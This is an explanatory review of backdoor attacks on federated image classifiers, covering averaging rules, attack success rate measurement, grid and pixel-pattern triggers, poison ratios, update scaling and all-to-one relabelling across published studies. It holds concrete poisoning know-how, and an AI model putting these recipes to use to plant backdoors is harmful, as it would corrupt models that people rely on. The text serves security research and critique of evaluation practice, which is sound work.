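# Grid-pattern triggers and all-to-one label poisoning in federated learning backdoor attacks

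## How a backdoor enters a federated image classifier

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. A central server sends the current model to participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the resulting changes, which the server averages to update the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. The photographs and typed text on phones could improve image and language models, but much of this data is too private or too large to collect in a data centre.

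A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored image classifier might label ordinary pictures correctly but label any picture with a few white bars in the corner as a bird. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) extended these attacks from centrally trained models to federated learning. There, an attacker can plant a backdoor without access to a central dataset by taking part as a client, because the server averages what its clients send back.

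### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and every round has the same steps.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random. Studies of image classifiers often simulate 100 clients and pick 10 of them per round.
2. The server sends each selected client the current shared model, which is a long list of numerical parameters.
3. Each selected client trains its copy on its own images. It works through them in small batches, adjusts the parameters after each batch so as to reduce the classification error, and may go over the whole set several times.
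4. The client sends back its update, the difference between the model it now has and the one it received.
5. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the old shared model and starts the next round.

In the notation of Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, a much-copied paper on backdoors that several clients plant together, the last step is

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

Here G(t) is the shared model at round t and G(t+1) is the model that replaces it. L_i is client i's model after local training, so L_i − G(t) is that client's update. The sum Σ runs over the n clients selected in the round. The factor η, the server's learning rate, sets how far the shared model moves towards the average of the clients' models. If a parameter is 0.50, and nine of ten clients leave it unchanged while the tenth returns 0.90, the clients' average is 0.54. The shared model's new value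 is then 0.54 if η is 1, or 0.504, a tenth of the way there, if η is 0.1.

The letter n is easy to misread. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who first wrote the rule in this form, use n for all clients in the system and m for those selected. Their image experiments use η = 1 and n = 100, while Xie and colleagues use η = 0.1 and n = 10 on the same dataset. Both settings give a single update a weight of one hundredth in the shared model.

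Researchers call this averaging rule FedAvg, although the original version by McMahan and colleagues weights each client by the number of training examples it holds. Most backdoor studies that follow Bagdasaryan and colleagues weight all clients equally. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, explains that they do so because the server cannot check how much data a client has, so a malicious client could exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence. Both versions remain in use, which is one of several reasons why figures from different papers do not match.

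McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of pairs of digit classifiers trained separately on 600 images each. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Each federated round starts all clients from the same parameters, so the average keeps much of what they learn separately. What a malicious client trains into its model can also carry into the average, but its update is only one of many, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the other clients' updates cancel most of an unamplified backdoor.

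### Why the server cannot inspect the images

When a classifier is trained centrally, whoever manages the data can inspect it and easily spot a picture of a lorry with white bars in one corner and the label "bird". In federated learning, that picture exists only on the malicious client's device. The server cannot demand to see clients' images without giving up the privacy that federated learning is designed to protect. It also does not observe the training. It receives an update and cannot directly check which images, labels or settings produced it.

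Most defences look for evidence of an attack in the updates that clients send, but the server cannot always see these individually. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, it learns only their total. Bagdasaryan and colleagues regard this as a decisive help to the attacker, since the server can then neither notice an odd update nor trace it to a client. Much of the later literature assumes the server can see more. Dao and colleagues, for example, let it see every individual update but give it no clean images for testing the model.

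Even when the server can see individual updates, they are also hard to judge because honest clients differ so much. One phone may hold mostly pictures of dogs and another mostly pictures of cars, so the models they return will differ too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a server that rejected every inaccurate or unusual local model would lose the diversity that federated learning is designed to use.

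### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

A backdoor attacker wants two things at once: the target label on every triggered image, and normal behaviour on everything else. Each has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model labels correctly; some papers call it main-task accuracy. The attack success rate, or ASR, concerns the triggered images. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoor attacks by several clients together, define it as the share of triggered test images *not belonging to the target class* that the model assigns to the target class:

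ASR = Pr[ f(x with trigger) = y* , given y ≠ y* ]

where f is the model, x a test image, y its true class and y* the target class.

The condition y ≠ y* prevents correctly classified images of the target class from counting as successful attacks. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has ten classes with exactly 1,000 test images in each, according to Krizhevsky in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. If the target is "bird" and the trigger is stamped on all 10,000 test images, a perfect classifier with no backdoor still labels only the 1,000 birds as birds. Counting those birds would give an ASR of 10%, while excluding them gives 0 of 9,000.

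Bagdasaryan and colleagues encountered this floor when they tried to plant a pixel-pattern backdoor with poisoned data alone. The measured backdoor accuracy stayed at 10%, which they correctly read as complete failure because a tenth of the images are birds. The inflation shrinks as the true rate rises. If the model still classifies triggered birds as birds, a true ASR of 50% is measured as 55%, and one of 90% as 91%. The error is therefore largest at low ASRs, where readers check whether a defence has worked. The floor also varies by dataset. With 200 classes of equal size it is only 0.5%, and with unequal classes it depends on which one the attacker targets.

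Xie and colleagues state that they removed target-class images before testing. Other papers leave this unclear. The formula in the survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, divides by all triggered samples, with no exclusion. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BapFL*, define ASR as accuracy on the poisoned test data, but they appear to have excluded the target class. With one defence on, they report an ASR of 0.47% and a clean accuracy of 98.5% on handwritten digits. A model that accurate would have had an ASR close to 10% if triggered images of the target digit had been counted.

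ASR and clean accuracy mean little on their own. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the attackers poisoned every image in their batches, and the shared model ended up giving every input the target label. Its ASR was 100%, but its clean accuracy was about 10%, so anyone using it would notice at once that it was broken.

A high attack success rate (ASR) does not by itself prove that poisoning caused it. Dao and colleagues tested an attack called IBA, which optimises its trigger against the model, and saw an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any malicious client had trained on a poisoned image, so the trigger was fooling a clean model. A small fixed pattern is much less likely to do that, but measuring the ASR before the attack begins is easy and shows whether it does. A server in real use cannot compute an ASR because it does not know the trigger.

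### What the attacker controls

Papers differ on how much control the attacker has over a malicious client. In the weaker case, the attacker can change only the client's images and labels, and the client's software trains and reports normally. Ye and colleagues call this a black-box attack, while Dao and colleagues call it data poisoning. In the stronger case, the attacker also controls local training. They can choose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the quantity to optimise, and can edit the update before sending it, for instance by scaling it up so that averaging does not dilute it. This is usually called a white-box attack or model poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues add a third level, "full-box", in which the attacker replaces the training procedure, for example with one that also learns to generate the poisoned images.

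Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the stronger attacker, who can manipulate model updates as well as poison data, and can change tactics from round to round. This attacker cannot control how the server combines updates or how honest clients train. In their next-word prediction experiment with about 80,000 participants, an attacker who could manipulate updates needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while one who could only poison data needed 400.

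The two cases are less distinct in image experiments than their names suggest. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues have honest clients train on their data twice per round and malicious clients six times, at half the learning rate. On handwritten digits, honest clients make one pass and malicious clients ten. Lian and colleagues do not scale malicious updates, but they still give malicious clients six passes on CIFAR-10 and honest clients two. An attacker who could only add altered pictures to a phone's photo library could not change how the phone trains. These results therefore provide little evidence of how far an attacker could get with altered data alone.

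Many experiments also assume that the malicious clients take part in every round, although clients do not choose when the server selects them. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, only 2 of 50 clients are malicious, but both join three honest clients in each round and so supply two of every five updates. In the main setting of Lian and colleagues, 4 of 100 clients are malicious. The server samples malicious and honest clients alike, ten per round, so an average round contains 0.4 malicious clients.

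### Datasets, batches and partitions

Five public image collections recur in this literature.

- MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, recommend for trying out methods with little preparation.
- Fashion-MNIST, by Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, replaces the digits with ten kinds of clothing and accessories and keeps MNIST's format: 70,000 grey images of 28 by 28 pixels.
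- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, showing six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, comprises more than 50,000 photographs of road signs in 43 classes of unequal size, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, in *The German traffic sign recognition benchmark*, used for a competition in 2011.
- Tiny ImageNet, in the version that Xie and colleagues use, has 200 classes with 500 training images each, at 64 by 64 pixels.

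MNIST is by far the easiest of these datasets. Xiao and colleagues made Fashion-MNIST to replace it, partly because classifiers had already passed 99.7% accuracy on the digits. For the same reason, a backdoor result that holds only on MNIST deserves some caution.

None of the five datasets comes divided among clients, so researchers have to split the data themselves. With 100 clients, each gets an average of 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. At the usual batch size of 64, that makes about eight batches per pass over the client's data.

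Real users have different mixes of classes, but an even random split would give every client roughly the same mix. Data with unequal mixes is called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Experimenters commonly imitate it with the Dirichlet distribution, whose outcomes are sets of proportions that add up to one. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) describes the procedure for CIFAR-10. For each client, the experimenter draws class proportions q from Dir(αp), where p is the overall class mix (a tenth for each class) and α is a positive number called the concentration. The client then receives images in those proportions. A large α gives all clients nearly the same mix, and as α approaches zero, each client ends up with images of a single class.

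Backdoor studies most often set α to 0.5. Ye and colleagues observe that at or below this value, a client typically has two or three dominant classes and few or no images from the rest. But the choice of α varies widely. Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in different papers, and Xie and colleagues go down to 0.01 for Tiny ImageNet. Even the same α may produce different amounts of skew, depending on how it is applied. The formula above divides α among the ten classes, so α = 0.5 gives each class a weight of only 0.05. An experimenter who gives every class the full 0.5 gets a much less skewed partition but reports the same α.

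### The standard recipe

Ye and colleagues describe the usual attack in a paper on personalised federated learning, where each client keeps part of the model to itself. The trigger is a grid pattern, a few small blocks of pixels in a regular arrangement. The labelling is all-to-one, meaning a malicious client gives every poisoned image the same target label, class 2, whatever the image shows. In each batch of 64, the client poisons 20 images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10, and leaves the rest correctly labelled. The attack starts once the shared model's accuracy has levelled off, at round 50 for MNIST, 200 for Fashion-MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10.

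Little of this was new in 2023. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already stamped a pixel pattern on 5 images in a batch of 64 and relabelled them as birds, which are class 2 in CIFAR-10, counting from zero. Xie and colleagues kept that count and label for CIFAR-10, and for MNIST they poisoned 20 images per batch and relabelled them as the digit 2. Lian and colleagues used the same counts and target label in November 2026. This makes results easier to compare across eight years of work, but it also means that a good deal of what researchers believe about federated backdoors rests on one target class and two poison ratios, 8% and 31% of a batch.

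## The grid trigger and other fixed pixel patterns

The pixel pattern in the standard recipe is older than federated backdoors. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced it for the case where a company pays an outsider to train its neural network. The company tests the finished model on its own images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A backdoored model passes because those images do not contain the trigger. Federated papers such as those by Xie and colleagues and Ye and colleagues cite the 2019 journal version.

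### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues began with an ordinary convolutional network that classified 99.5% of clean MNIST digits correctly. They tried two triggers in the bottom right corner: a single bright pixel, and a small pattern of several bright pixels. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They added triggered copies of randomly chosen training images to the training set, gave the copies new labels and retrained the network. In some cases they had to adjust the training settings to get the network to learn the backdoor.

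They ran 90 attacks with the single pixel, one for every ordered pair of different digits. Each attack trained the network to classify triggered images of one digit as another. The least successful attack, which turned 1s into 5s, failed to produce the attacker's label on 0.09% of triggered images, so all 90 backdoors had an ASR of at least 99.91%. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

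Another attack made the network classify every triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. This is harder to learn, because the network must still recognise the digit before it gives the wrong answer. The error on triggered images averaged 0.56%. On clean images it was 0.48%, slightly below the unpoisoned network's 0.50%.

These results support the grid trigger less directly than the many citations suggest. Gu and colleagues wrote that all their MNIST attacks succeeded, but gave no separate error rate for the multi-pixel pattern from which the grid trigger was derived. None of those attacks used all-to-one labels.

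Their second set of experiments used photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, placed on the lower part of the sign, and the backdoor made the network label stop signs as speed-limit signs. A plain yellow square worked on 90.3% of stop signs, a picture of a flower on 93.7% and a picture of a bomb on 94.2%. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

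### Two designs called a grid

Bagdasaryan and colleagues brought the pixel pattern into federated learning, but only for comparison with earlier work. They were more interested in "semantic" backdoors, which respond to features that some unaltered photographs already have. A pixel pattern is less convenient for an attacker, who has to alter images again when the finished model is in use, but a researcher can easily stamp it on any test image and measure the ASR on thousands of them. Xie and colleagues used a pixel pattern with a new shape as the main trigger in their experiments.

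When Ye and colleagues write that federated attacks have made extensive use of "the grid pattern", they cite Gu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues together. The two designs are quite different. Gu and colleagues give a small "x" in the corner of the image as an example of their trigger. The smallest x that pixels can form has five bright pixels, at the corners and centre of a 3×3 square, with four dark pixels between them. That is a tiny checkerboard. Xie and colleagues use four separate white bars, two above and two below, in the top left corner. On MNIST the pattern looks like this, with # for a white pixel and a dot for a pixel that keeps its original value:

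```
####..####
..........
..........
####..####
```

The design has three parameters: bar width, the gap between bars, and the pattern's distance from the top left of the image. For MNIST, these are 4, 2 and 0 pixels. Each bar is one pixel high, so the four bars change 16 of the image's 784 pixels, or 2.0%. The whole pattern is 10 pixels wide (4 + 2 + 4) and 4 pixels high (1 + 2 + 1).

For CIFAR-10, the bars are 6 pixels wide with gaps of 3. The trigger covers 24 of the image's 1,024 pixels (2.3%) and fits in a 15-by-5 box. Tiny ImageNet has larger images, so Xie and colleagues made the bars 10 pixels wide and 2 high, with gaps of 2. This version covers 80 of 4,096 pixels (2.0%) and fits in a 22-by-6 box. Lian and colleagues still used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 versions in 2026.

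Xie and colleagues use "trigger size" to mean the width of one bar, which is 4 pixels on MNIST. The term could also refer to the 16 pixels that change in an MNIST image or the 40-pixel box around them.

### Stamping as a mask operation

All these triggers follow the same rule, which researchers usually write as

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image and x' the triggered one. The mask m is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 where the trigger goes and a 0 elsewhere. The pattern δ holds the trigger's pixel values, and ⊙ means multiplying two grids position by position. Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a pixel has the value 0.3. Under a white bar, its new value is (1 − 1) × 0.3 + 1 × 1 = 1. Outside the bars, it is (1 − 0) × 0.3 + 0 × δ = 0.3, unchanged. For a colour image, the same calculation applies to red, green and blue separately. *Backdoor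 Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) describes the same replacement in words, for a trigger of 4×4 pixels at the lower left of CIFAR-10 images. Mask values between 0 and 1 would make the trigger partly transparent.

Since m and δ are the same for every image, the pixels under the mask always end up with the same values, but the amount of change varies because x' − x = m ⊙ (δ − x). In the black corner of an MNIST digit, each of the 16 pixels changes from 0 to 1. In a CIFAR-10 photograph with a white sky in the top left, the white bars leave the image almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner is always dark in MNIST, but there is no equivalent check for photographs.

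### Why a convolutional network learns the pattern easily

A convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the products. For example, a filter might be two rows high and four columns wide, with weights of +1 in the upper row and −1 in the lower row. Over an evenly lit area, the two rows cancel and the result is 0. Over one of the MNIST bars, with four white pixels above four black ones, the result is 4, the highest possible. A triggered 7 and a triggered 3 both give 4, because neither digit reaches the corner. In a photograph, the pixels below the bar vary, but the bar still contributes the same amount.

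This filter would also respond to the lower edge of a thick pen stroke, so it cannot identify the trigger on its own. Later layers can use the position of the response, since a response in the corner is unusual on MNIST. They can also combine responses, for example from four bars with the right spacing.

The constant pattern also makes the trigger easier to learn during training. Each image changes a filter's weights in proportion to the pixel values under the filter. Handwritten 7s differ in slant, thickness and position, so their changes partly cancel, while the trigger has the same pixel values in every poisoned image, so its changes add up. With all-to-one labels, the trigger's changes also all push the network towards the same label.

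Gu and colleagues displayed the first-layer filters of two MNIST networks, one trained on the single pixel and one on the pattern. Each had filters that appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, which they think is partly because the sticker appeared at many sizes and angles. Instead, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present. A backdoor therefore does not need a trigger of fixed size and position, but these allow the network to recognise the trigger at a much earlier stage.

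Gu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor would survive if someone reused the traffic-sign network for a related task. They kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored network and retrained all the later layers on clean images of Swedish traffic signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. A network built the same way from one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When they multiplied the input weights of the three groups of neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker but only to 68.3% on clean signs.

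However, a small pattern is not always easy to learn. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), a study of centrally trained models, compared several triggers. One was a 3×3 patch of random pixels, at a randomly chosen position that was the same in every image. On CIFAR-10, the patch and several other triggers worked. On Tiny ImageNet and two other datasets of more complex images, the network could learn only the patch, although the researchers describe the other triggers as relatively simple and small too. For Tiny ImageNet, they added the patch to 10 of the 500 training images (2%) in each source class.

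### How size and location change the result

Xie and colleagues varied the size and position of their pattern separately. In these tests, four attackers each trained on one of the four bars and sent a single update, scaled up by a factor of 100. The researchers stamped all four bars on test images and measured the ASR just after the last attacker's update, then again 40 rounds later on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet and 90 rounds later on CIFAR-10.

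Wider bars gave a higher ASR at both times, but the gains levelled off, and Xie and colleagues conclude that very large triggers have little benefit. They found that bars only one pixel wide worked badly on MNIST, and suggest that a single pixel is too small for the shared model to recognise. Dividing the pattern among attackers cannot fully explain the poor result, because one attacker who used all four pixels was not very successful either, and its ASR fell below 10% within four rounds.

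This seems to contradict Gu and colleagues, whose networks responded to one pixel almost without fail. The difference is probably due to training. Gu and colleagues controlled all of the training, and nobody trained the network on clean data afterwards. In the federated test, each attacker sent one update, and honest clients then went on training the shared model. A convolutional network can clearly detect a single pixel, but a backdoor that depends on one pixel may not survive for long among honest updates. Xie and colleagues similarly limit their conclusion to attacks that use one scaled update.

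To test the effect of location, they moved the pattern diagonally from the top left corner until it touched the right edge, and then down that edge to the bottom. On MNIST, the ASR followed a U-shaped curve, high when the pattern was near a corner and low when it was over the middle of the image. On Tiny ImageNet, only the ASR after 40 rounds followed this curve. They report no such curve for CIFAR-10.

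On MNIST, the paper gives the "main accuracy" after 40 rounds as 1.45% with the pattern in the centre and 91.57% with the pattern in the top left corner. Main accuracy is another name for clean accuracy, but these figures are almost certainly attack success rates (ASRs). A classifier that gave every digit the same label would still be right about 10% of the time, so a clean accuracy of 1.45% makes little sense. Xie and colleagues also write that clean accuracy returns to normal a few rounds after an attack. The paper uses the figures to support a claim about how quickly the model forgets the backdoor, and the plot beside them has a separate curve for the ASR after 40 rounds. If the figures are ASRs, a backdoor in the corner was still almost fully effective after 40 rounds, while one in the centre had practically disappeared.

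Their explanation is that the middle of the image usually contains the main object. Honest clients need those pixels to recognise digits, so their training keeps changing how the model uses them and overwrites the backdoor. The corners of an MNIST image contain no information about the digit. A test on personal loan records, where the trigger consists of unusual values in a few columns, is consistent with this explanation. The ASR was still 85.72% after 20 rounds when the attackers chose columns that a clean model hardly used, but 0% when they chose columns that mattered for the prediction.

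Xie and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. A backdoored model classified a clean image of a 4 correctly, and the top left corner contributed nothing to the prediction. When the full pattern was added to that corner, the model predicted 2, the target label, and the heat map shifted to the pattern.

The usual corner position thus favours the attacker, at least on MNIST. A high ASR there does not show that the same bars would work as well across the middle of a digit. The exact shape appears to matter less. Xie and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the bars with the letters "ICLR" and with a pair of glasses, and compared divided and complete triggers again.

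### Other fixed marks

Researchers have used many other marks. *PerDoor* (Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2022) represents the conventional attack with a cross in the top left corner of CIFAR-10 images and compares it with a new method that computes a different trigger for each image. Over 5,000 rounds after a single attack, the PerDoor method had on average 10.5 times the ASR of the cross. But it also chooses which of the model's parameters to change, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the trigger.

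*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes its trigger as a double equals sign. The strokes are 7 pixels wide and 1 pixel high, with gaps of 1 pixel in both directions, and the pattern starts 2 pixels from the top left corner. Two equals signs side by side have four strokes, so this is the bar grid with longer bars and smaller gaps. It covers 28 pixels in a box of 15 by 3.

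With 4 malicious clients out of 20 and plain averaging, Karakulev and colleagues measured an ASR of 98% on MNIST, 83% on Fashion-MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10. They used source-specific labelling, from class 0 to class 8. The trigger alone does not account for these results, because the malicious clients also changed how they trained, which the researchers found necessary for a high ASR without a loss of clean accuracy.

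The largest mark is a white square of 10×10 pixels, which Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) stamped on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images in *FL-CLEANER*. It covers 100 of 784 pixels, over six times as many as the bars of Xie and colleagues. For attacks that divide the trigger among clients, they cut the square into four 5×5 pieces, each with more pixels than the whole bar grid on MNIST.

The extra size did not produce a reliable backdoor. With 30% of clients malicious and no defence, the divided square reached an ASR of 95.4% on MNIST, but clean accuracy was only 21.2%, so the model may have been giving the target label to most images, with or without a trigger. On Fashion-MNIST the ASR was 6.1% and clean accuracy 65.8%. Ben Ghali and colleagues also tested Neurotoxin, an attack that restricts which parameters the malicious clients change. Its ASR was 9.1% on MNIST and 100% on Fashion-MNIST.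 These erratic results reflect the training conditions more than the square.

| Trigger | Used by | Image size | Pixels in trigger | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | Gu and colleagues | 28×28 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 3×3 random patch | *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* | 32×32 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 4×4 patch | *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* | 32×32 | up to 16 | up to 1.6% |
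| Four bars of 4×1 | Xie and colleagues | 28×28 | 16 | 2.0% |
| Four bars of 6×1 | Xie and colleagues | 32×32 | 24 | 2.3% |
| Double equals sign | Karakulev and colleagues | 32×32 | 28 | 2.7% |
| 10×10 square | Ben Ghali and colleagues | 28×28 | 100 | 12.8% |

Some of these names have more than one meaning. "BadNet" originally meant a backdoored network, but it refers to the 3×3 random patch in the 2023 study of neural activations and to one of two attacks with 4×4 triggers in the lottery-ticket paper. If a paper says only that an attack "uses the BadNets trigger", readers cannot tell which pixels changed.

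*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) criticises fixed patches because someone has to choose their location, size and shape by hand, and because defences can easily detect the altered area. It also argues that a patch designed without regard to the model has a limited ASR, and that attackers do better to compute the trigger from the model. The criticism about choosing by hand is fair, given how much size and location mattered in Xie and colleagues' work. The argument about ASR is weaker, since the fixed double equals sign reached 98% and 99% on two datasets under plain averaging. Computed triggers also have the drawback that Dao and colleagues found with IBA, which fooled a clean model before any poisoning.

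*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) replaces fixed pixels with realistic additions to the scene, such as a small blue cap above a traffic sign. An image-editing model, MGIE, adds the object from a written instruction and fits its shape and shading to the photograph. In the notation above, both m and δ differ from image to image, so the network has to learn the general appearance of a cap instead of one set of pixel values. To test the backdoor, the researchers edited photographs that they had not used to make training triggers.

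### A multi-patch grid for vision transformers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks. Unlike these networks, vision transformers cut the image into square patches, turn each into a list of numbers called a token, and calculate how strongly each token should influence every other. This calculation, called attention, links opposite corners of an image as directly as neighbouring patches.

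*Multi-Patch Grid Attack* (2026) adapts the grid to this design. Its trigger has an 8×8-pixel patch in each of the four corners (256 pixels in total) at 0.9 of full brightness, and a cross in the centre with lines one pixel wide at 0.6. In convolutional networks, Xie and colleagues had little success with pieces in the four corners and suspected that they were too far apart for local filters. However, Lian and colleagues later made a corner layout work.

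The experiments used a tumour classifier and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) brain scans divided among ten clients. The ASR was 94.13% and the clean accuracy was 86.13%. On a second set of scans, they were 95.00% and 89.33%. The ASR was still 87.00% after the attack stopped and training continued for 15 rounds with only honest clients. The study is a preprint, first posted on April 8, 2026, and has been submitted to a journal.

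The researchers also tried ten defences and report that none succeeded. To succeed, a defence had to keep ASR below 40% and clean accuracy above 85%, and score above 0.70 on F1, which combines the share of attackers it catches with how often the participants it flags are attackers. The accuracy requirement is strict. On the first set of scans, the model's clean accuracy under attack was only 86.13%, so a defence that lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points would fail even if it removed the backdoor completely.

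*Multi-Patch Grid Attack* attributes its high ASR to the trigger's alignment with the borders of the transformer's patches. The trigger had a higher ASR than the BadNets and DBA triggers under every defence, but those triggers also differ from it in shape, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of alignment. Moving the same five-part trigger a few pixels off the patch borders would be a more direct test. The trigger's location may also have raised its ASR. Brain scans usually have a dark background, so their corners probably matter as little to honest clients as the corners of an MNIST image.

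## Relabelling every triggered image to one class

In the standard attack, a malicious client adds a pixel pattern to images and chooses a label for each one. The choice of label affects how many images the client can relabel, how easily the model learns the backdoor, and which layers of the network have to change.

### Four labelling rules

A labelling rule maps an image's true label y to the label a(y) that the attacker assigns when the trigger is present. The table shows four rules applied to handwritten digits.

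| Rule | Assigned label | A triggered 3 becomes | A triggered 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | a(y) = 2 for every y | 2 | 2 |
| Source-specific | a(7) = 2; other digits keep their labels | 3 | 2 |
| All-to-all | a(y) = y + 1, and 9 becomes 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Multi-target | 2 with trigger A, 5 with trigger B | 2 or 5 | 2 or 5 |

The standard method uses the all-to-one rule. The stop-sign attack of Gu and colleagues and the double-equals-sign attack of Karakulev and colleagues are source-specific. The attack that relabelled each triggered digit as the next digit up is all-to-all. In a multi-target attack, the label depends on which of several triggers the image carries.

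Gu and colleagues' formal definition of a backdoor covers all four rules. The attacker chooses a function l(x) that labels each triggered input x, and this label must differ from the one an honestly trained model would give. Under the all-to-one rule, a triggered 2 labelled "2" does not meet that condition, which is another reason to leave target-class images out of the attack success rate (ASR).

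The ASR must also follow the relabelling rule, so for a source-specific attack it counts only triggered images of the source class. An ASR of 90% may therefore be measured on a tenth of the test set in one paper and on nine tenths in another.

### Conflicting names

Papers use different names for these rules. *Sniper Backdoor* (Abad, Paguada and colleagues, 2022), which studies a malicious server that plants a backdoor in a single client's model, uses "one-to-all" for relabelling images of every class to one target. Most readers would expect that name to mean the reverse. The paper's term for the source-specific rule, "source class-targeted", is clearer.

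Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) present *FL-PBM*, a defence that cleans clients' data before training. They name attacks by the number of triggers instead of the number of original classes. Their "one-to-one" attack has one trigger and one target label, whatever the image's original class, so it is the all-to-one rule. A reader who counts classes would mistake it for the source-specific rule. Their "one-to-N" attack uses variants of one trigger, each with its own target label.

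Wehbi and colleagues use "N-to-one" in two ways. Their text describes several different triggers that share a target class and could each work alone. Their formula instead adds all the triggers to the same image, and they explain that the backdoor responds only when every part is present, which is close to the divided pattern of Xie and colleagues. Because such names are used inconsistently, the only safe way to identify an attack is to find the sentence or formula that states which images get which label.

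### Why the trigger becomes the best clue

Suppose a malicious client holds equal numbers of all ten digits and poisons 20 randomly chosen images in a batch of 64. The 20 images show a mix of digits, but the client labels them all "2". The digit in each image therefore gives no information about its label, and the trigger is the only feature the images share.

All the triggered images in the batch are labelled "2", compared with about a tenth of the untriggered ones, which really are 2s. A 7 in the batch is labelled "2" only if it has the trigger, which happens in about 31% of cases. A network that detects the trigger can therefore predict the assigned label of all 20 triggered images without using the digit.

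Under the all-to-all rule, a network has to recognise the digit as well as the trigger, because a triggered 3 and a triggered 7 need different labels.

In source-specific labelling, the attacker wants the trigger to work only on one class, such as 7s. If the client stamps the trigger only on 7s, the batch contains no triggered images of other digits, so training on it does not penalise a network that classifies every triggered digit as a 2. The backdoor may then spread to other classes. To prevent this, the attacker would have to include triggered images of other classes with their correct labels. Measuring ASR only on the source class cannot show whether a backdoor is source-specific.

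### The effect on the last layer

The labels also have a direct effect on the network's last layer, and for one part of that layer the size of the effect is easy to calculate. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers h, its features. For each class k, the last layer then computes a score

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights and b_k is the bias, a constant that the layer adds whatever the image shows. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), with the sum running over all classes j.

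Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for an image labelled y is −log p_y, or −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j). Raising b_k by a small amount raises z_k by the same amount. It changes the second term at the rate p_k and, if k is the label, the first term at the rate −1. The gradient for a single image is therefore p_k − 1 if its label is k, and p_k otherwise. Averaged over a batch, this gives

gradient for b_k = mean(p_k) − share(y = k)

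The gradient for the bias of class k is the average probability that the model gives to class k, minus the share of images labelled k. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), a tutorial study of attacks on federated fine-tuning, gives the same formula and points out that the gradient can be negative only if class k occurs in the batch. Training moves each parameter against its gradient, so a negative value raises the bias.

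Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the model is already accurate, as it is when the attack starts in the standard recipe. A correctly labelled image contributes almost nothing, because the model already gives its label a probability near 1. This includes about two of the 20 poisoned images, which already belonged to the target class. The other 18 are labelled "2", but the model gives "2" a probability near 0, so each contributes about −1. The gradient for the target's bias is therefore about −18/64, or −0.28.

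| Poisoned images in a batch of 64 | Images whose label changes | Share labelled as target | Gradient, target bias | Gradient, each other bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 17% | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| 20 | 18 | 38% | −0.28 | +0.03 |

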